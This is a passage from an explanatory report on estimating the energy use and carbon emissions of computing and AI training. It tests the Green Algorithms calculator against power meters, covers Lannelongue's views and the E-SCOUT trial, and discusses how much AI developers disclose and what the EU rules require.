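| Personal computer, one GPU | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 77% |

CodeCarbon is a program that reads the machine's own power sensors during a run. Its estimates were closer to the meter readings on both servers, while those from Green Algorithms were closer on the personal computer.

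Green Algorithms underestimated electricity use most where the GPUs were least busy. It is meant to count only the electricity used by one task, so for training on the cluster node it counted 14% of the GPUs' rated power. But the node drew about 745 watts with nothing running, 73% of what it drew during training. The estimate averaged 575 watts, less than the node drew while idle.

Whether this is an error depends on whether anyone else could have used the machine. On a shared server, it makes sense to count only each task's own share of the power. When one user reserves all eight GPUs and leaves most of that capacity unused, nobody else can use it, so the idle power should count toward that user's task. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues recommend reserving only what a task needs. When they used two of the node's GPUs instead of eight, the training finished in 77 minutes instead of two hours,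 and the Green Algorithms estimate fell to 0.47 kWh.

These results also depend on the researchers' own measurements of GPU usage, which they admit are not easy to make. With the default usage factor of 1, the estimate for the cluster node would have been about 5.8 kWh, nearly three times the meter reading. The default would also have overestimated energy use on the other two machines, by roughly a quarter to a half.

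Green Algorithms estimated 1.92 kWh and 0.80 kWh for the two servers, close to the wattmeter readings of 2.10 and 0.83. But its estimates include the default PUE of 1.67, which covers overhead that the wattmeters didn't measure. Including this overhead happened to offset most of the tool's underestimate of the energy the servers themselves used.

Green Algorithms was less accurate for the one-minute task, estimating between 25% and 52% of the metered energy. This supports Tarara's doubts about using the formula for short jobs, although two of the three meters took only one reading during the task. Both networks were tiny by current standards, and the published values come from single runs, some of which the researchers repeated as a check.

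*The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026) used Green Algorithms alongside CodeCarbon on the grounds that CodeCarbon tends to underestimate and that an earlier comparison had found Green Algorithms closer to power meter readings. On the two servers in the 2023 test, Green Algorithms is closer only if the default PUE is left in its estimate.

### Do the results hold for large training runs?

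Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Green Algorithms' estimates with power-meter readings from a full-scale training run. The nearest evidence is in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which analysed power readings from servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Its largest case was a benchmark that trains a GPT-3-sized model on 64 servers for just under an hour, which is far less than a full training run.

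Each server in that benchmark drew 7.67 kilowatts on average. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts, so an estimate based on that rating would be 33% too high. Counting only the eight GPUs at their TDP of 700 watts each, as in the BLOOM study, gives 5.6 kilowatts, which is 27% too low. Adding memory at the Green Algorithms rate raises the estimate to 6.3 kilowatts, which is 17% too low, and adding the main processors would narrow the gap further. The calculator's formula should therefore be much more accurate for a busy server than it was for the half-empty cluster node. An idle server drew 1.8 kilowatts, less than a quarter of its average in the benchmark.

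Newer tests of other tools have had mixed results. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared CodeCarbon and a TDP-based calculation with a plug-in meter and found errors of up to 40%, but on one workstation that was running trained models, not training them. *TokenJoule* (2026) describes a more detailed model of GPU energy use, which predicted training energy with average errors of 3% to 4.4% on one to eight GPUs. Those errors were measured against the GPUs' own sensors, so the result leaves out the rest of the server.

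Full usage may also be a worse assumption for recent training methods than it was for BLOOM. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which some GPUs generate long answers and others update the model based on how good those answers are. The updating GPUs spent about 75% of their time waiting and drew 130 to 220 watts each, whereas Green Algorithms, with a usage factor of 1, would count each at 700 watts.

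## What does Lannelongue say about AI, and what do developers disclose?

Lannelongue's public comments on AI focus more on whether a computation is worth its emissions than on how precise the estimates are. He gave his fullest account in an article for BCS, the UK's institute for IT, written around 2021 while he was a PhD student. He called AI's growing computing needs "a real source of concern", but warned that AI "may be the tree that hides the forest", because genetics, physics and astronomy also rely on heavy computing. He cited, among other examples, a study of Australian astronomers, who emitted an average of more than 37 tonnes of CO2e each per year, counting travel and offices as well as computing.

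Lannelongue wanted scientists to weigh a project's environmental impact before it starts, as they already do with its financial cost, and to report footprints routinely. In Advanced Science News' *Measuring computers' carbon footprint with "Green Algorithms"* (2021) he set a stricter test, that the benefits should outweigh the environmental impact "for every single project, not only overall". A wasteful analysis would fail that test even in a valuable field. The test is hard to apply because Green Algorithms estimates only the footprint. Researchers rarely know what a finding will be worth before they have it, and they can't measure its value in the same units as emissions.

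The French environment ministry required applicants to a €40 million call for "frugal AI" projects to use the calculator, according to a May 2024 Health Data Research UK article on the work of Lannelongue and colleagues.

In 2023 Lannelongue, Inouye and others published the GREENER principles for computational science (Governance, Responsibility, Estimation, Energy and embodied impacts, New collaborations, Education and Research). According to the University of Cambridge's summary, *Act now to prevent uncontrolled rise in carbon footprint of computational science*, institutions should tell each user the carbon footprint of their computing, because computing seems free to most academics. They should also consider moving work to cleaner grids, while taking account of fairness between countries. They should avoid keeping duplicate datasets, since storing one terabyte for a year emits about 10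 kg of CO2e, including the equipment's life-cycle emissions. The summary also warns that more efficient data centres may lead to more computing, a rebound effect like the Jevons paradox.

### Does measuring change anything?

Lannelongue seems to have made few comments on AI to the press in 2025 or 2026, so his slides from July 2026 are the best guide to his current view. He opened with the benefits and drawbacks of computing in general, and his first detailed example was an AI model. He then discussed hardware, citing an estimate that GPT-4 needed up to 8,800 GPUs containing 7 tonnes of toxic elements, before moving on to other environmental harms besides carbon. He also told the audience that the people who suffer most from climate change benefit least from "the code we write". In the BCS article, he had reported other researchers' similar criticism of large language models, but by 2026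 he was applying it to scientific computing as a whole.

AI is still one of several subjects for Lannelongue, and the Cambridge Sustainable Computing Lab lists it beside physics and biology. His confidence in calculators has changed more. In 2021 he told Advanced Science News that showing scientists the size of their footprint "goes a long way toward changing habits". In 2026 he put the same idea as a question, "Does it make any difference?", and wrote on a later slide, "Calculators are not the goal."

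His lab is now testing the idea in E-SCOUT, the Environmentally Sustainable Computing User Trial. This large, multi-centre trial examines whether carbon reporting tools reduce the environmental impact of scientific computing and how to make them work better. The team doesn't appear to have published a protocol or results, so the number of centres, the length of the trial and the comparison group aren't public. A related tool, the Green Algorithms dashboard, was available as a pre-release by July 2026. It shows energy use and emissions for each user, research group and department without requiring people to enter every job by hand.

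Information may reduce energy use less than price does. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (Kamatar, 2026) describes a survey of 316 users of high-performance computers and reports that tying the cost of computing to energy use can cut that energy use by 40%. A dashboard doesn't change that cost. If E-SCOUT finds little effect, charging for energy would be an obvious next step.

AI researchers seldom report their carbon footprint. McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026), in *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, used a language model to search the 5,285 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. About 40% of the papers reported their computational cost in some form, but only about 1% mentioned sustainability or environmental impact. Many of the papers that reported computational cost presumably had most of the information Green Algorithms needs. McGinness and colleagues want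 the conference to require a carbon figure in every paper, and they expect that recording emissions will reduce them, as keeping a food diary can improve a diet. E-SCOUT should show whether that expectation is reasonable.

### What do Mistral's 20,400 tonnes cover?

Lannelongue's opening example used Large 2, an AI model from the French company Mistral AI. His slide attributes 20,400 tonnes of CO2e over 18 months to training the model, but the figure almost certainly includes its use as well.

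The confusion about what the figure covers starts with Mistral AI's own wording. The company's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) introduces the figure as the footprint of training, then dates it "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage". Carbone 4, the consultancy Mistral commissioned for the study, describes the scope in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) as everything from hardware manufacturing to training and inference. The Decoder, an AI news site, also reported the total as training plus 18 months of use.

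Even that description can't be quite right, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024 and customers had used it for only about six months by January 2025. The 18 months probably include the model's development.

Mistral's text doesn't divide the 20,400 tonnes between training and use. It puts the footprint of a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, at 1.14 grams of CO2e (a token is a word or part of a word). A billion such responses would emit 1,140 tonnes, or about 6% of the total, but Mistral doesn't report how many Large 2 produced. The company proposes that developers should have to publish the footprint of training and of a typical response, but it would keep the ratio of use to the whole life cycle optional, although readers would need that ratio to interpret the total.

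Because of the difference in scope, Mistral's figure also can't be compared directly with those of other companies. Meta reported 8,930 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, but that figure covers only training. Mistral's disclosure is still unusually broad. It includes figures for water and raw materials, and outside reviewers examined it.

### What do the largest developers publish?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic survey of company disclosure. It gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they revealed about their flagship models. Ten of them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, disclosed none of the key environmental information. Mistral is probably among the ten because the index focused on flagship models and Mistral's study covered an older one.

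The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and a different set of companies, but most companies that were scored in both years also did worse.

Meta and Google have published energy or emissions figures for training some models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. Luccioni and colleagues list 3,500 MWh and 1,354 tonnes for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and about 1,248 tonnes for a family of Google's Gemma models. Google had published no comparable figures for its flagship model, Gemini, by the time of the index, and neither had OpenAI or Anthropic for theirs. Patterson and colleagues, not OpenAI, estimated the 552 tonnes for GPT-3.

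OpenAI's best-known energy figure is for using a model rather than training it. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a ChatGPT request takes about 0.34 watt-hours. In Swissinfo's *AI giants accused of hiding environmental footprint*, Luccioni objected that nobody could verify the number, and that even a small amount becomes very large over billions of requests. At 0.34 watt-hours each, one billion daily requests would use 340 MWh a day, more than three-quarters of the electricity that Luccioni and colleagues calculated for BLOOM's final training run.

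Most AI use involves models with no environmental data at all. Luccioni and colleagues examined traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. They sorted it by what each model's developer had released:

| Disclosure | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Energy or emissions figures | 2% |
| Enough technical information for an outside estimate | 14% |
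| Neither | 84% |

Swissinfo wrongly reported the 84% as a share of all chatbot requests. It is a share of traffic on OpenRouter, which doesn't carry requests from ChatGPT's own app, for example. Including those requests would probably raise the share, since OpenAI's models are among those without disclosure. Among notable models, direct disclosure peaked in 2022, when developers published energy or emissions data for 10% of that year's releases.

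Small developers disclose little too. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts more than two million model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and finds environmental data for less than 0.2% of them. Its outside estimates for 292 models with published totals were within a factor of two of those totals in 74% of cases and within a factor of three in 82%. This is encouraging for models whose developers reveal some technical details, but less so for flagship models whose size is secret.

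### Could an outsider run the formula on a frontier model?

Someone who has the inputs can use the calculator in a few minutes, but outsiders usually lack the most important inputs for a leading company's newest model.

| Input | Is it public? | Effect of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and training time | Rarely | Changes the result in direct proportion |
| Power per chip | Usually, once the chip is known | Often tens of percent |
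| Usage factor | No | Moderate for a busy cluster, large for an idle one |
| Memory | No | Usually small |
| PUE | Sometimes, as a company average | 53% too high if a user enters 1.67 for a Google site at 1.09 |
| Carbon intensity | Yes, once the location is known | More than 70-fold between the extremes in the 2021 data |
| Pragmatic scaling factor | No | 1.5 to 5.3 in the three open projects with records |

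When the first row is missing, researchers can estimate it from the total computation, as Morand and colleagues did for some models, but that adds another guess.

Missing disclosures also make it hard to estimate the energy used to run a model. McGinness and colleagues calculate the number of arithmetic operations by multiplying the number of tokens by twice the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Customers can count their tokens from the bill, but almost no company publishes the number of active parameters in a proprietary model. The researchers recommend assuming 50 billion, roughly the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model that scores about as well on benchmarks. They call the result an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the error may be larger because models with similar scores can differ greatly in size.

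A developer could remove most of these problems by publishing how much electricity training used and where it ran. An electricity total for the whole data centre would replace every row from chips to PUE, and anyone could look up the carbon intensity for that location.

An emissions figure is less useful without an energy figure, as a disclosure by the Israeli company AI21 Labs shows. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 it gave its training energy as 570 to 760 MWh and its emissions as 2 to 300 tonnes. The top of the emissions range is 150 times the bottom, even though the energy range is narrow. Two tonnes would imply electricity at about 3.5 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the low end probably includes credit for renewable energy bought by the company or its supplier. By 2025 AI21 no longer disclosed either figure.

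Luccioni and colleagues object to that kind of credit, known as market-based accounting, because a company can buy certificates for renewable energy while its data centre runs on a grid that relies heavily on fossil fuels. They want mandatory location-based accounting, which uses the carbon intensity of the local grid. Mistral followed the same principle in its study and recommends it for later ones.

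### What do the rules require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record energy consumption in their technical documentation, The Decoder reports, and regulators can consider it when deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Developers can give either a known or an estimated figure. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

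The public learns little from this duty, because developers must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national regulator on request but don't have to publish it. The Act also exempts free and open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, although their developers are the most likely to publish energy figures anyway.

The Wellcome Trust, a research funder, requires grant holders to state how they will assess and tackle the environmental impacts of their computing, according to King's College London's *Sustainable computing*. Luccioni and colleagues want governments to require disclosure whenever they buy AI services. They name Green Algorithms among the tools developers could use to produce the figures, though a large company would do better to use its own meters.

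### Is there a good case against disclosure?

Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy. Anyone who knows a model's training energy and the type of chip can estimate the chip-hours, and from those the training cost and the scale of the company's computing. Luccioni and colleagues reply that food producers list ingredients and healthcare companies disclose side effects and prices, and both industries remain competitive. The comparison is loose, since an ingredient list omits the recipe. But a company could protect much of the sensitive information by publishing a rounded total some months after release, and Meta has published training figures while competing with firms that don't. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to withhold a training run's total energy, though it is a good reason to withhold the details.

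Another worry is that averages mislead. Luccioni and colleagues' own table supports this: GPU energy for 1,000 requests ranges from 0.06 watt-hours for a tiny question-answering model to 3,426 for a large text generator. A single average for a chatbot that handles both short questions and long research tasks would describe neither well. Publishing separate figures for different tasks, along with the method, would solve this and also show what Altman's 0.34 watt-hours covers.

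The argument that individual use is negligible is the best supported by the figures, at least for chat. Innes (2026), in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, describes a group of commentators who advise people to worry about their commute or diet instead. Twenty responses a day would emit about 8 kg of CO2e a year by Mistral's figure, which is 0.4% of the two tonnes per person that Lannelongue gives as the yearly target for meeting climate goals.

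AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can greatly increase the emissions from one person's AI use. McGinness and colleagues cite a headline about an OpenAI engineer who processed 210 billion tokens in one week. By their formula, processing those tokens would take about 3.5% of the computation that AI21 disclosed for training its model. At the same energy per operation and the US average carbon intensity used in the 2019 study, this would emit roughly 10 tonnes. The true figure could be several times higher or lower because the chips and the kind of work differ, but it is clearly not a negligible part of one person's footprint.

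Vanderbauwhede (2026), in *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres*, gives a different reply, based on construction. Companies build data centres before the demand exists, and electricity generators keep fossil-fuel plants open or build new ones to supply them. Vanderbauwhede argues that the generators will then try to sell all the power they can produce, so emissions will rise whatever any one user does. The last step is the weakest, because a plant burns no fuel if nobody buys its power. But the expansion is large enough to matter. The Institute for Research Software's *Hidden Figures, Hidden Costs*, a November 2026 article by Kirsty Pringle, puts data centres at 0.5% of global CO2 emissions, with projections of 1% to 1.4% by 2030. Those figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI.

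Finally, AI may cut emissions elsewhere. Boursorama's *Derrière l'empreinte carbone de l'IA, un possible outil pour le climat* (2026) cites better electricity grids and weather forecasts. Pringle notes that AI models such as GraphCast produce forecasts faster and with less energy than conventional simulations. Lannelongue and colleagues had estimated that running one of those simulations, ICON, emits about 2.5 tonnes of CO2e a day.

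Larger claims have much less support. A popular figure is that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10%. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and didn't publish the calculation. A credible estimate would need to compare emissions with and without the AI and allow for rebound effects. Luccioni also told Swissinfo that much of the useful climate work uses methods other than generative AI, so the benefits of that work don't justify a chatbot's footprint.

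Lannelongue accepts that computing can help the climate. In his slides, he quotes a Royal Society standard that the benefits of digital technologies built to help reach net zero must "outweigh their own emissions". An outsider would need energy figures to apply that standard to a proprietary model, and most developers keep those figures private.
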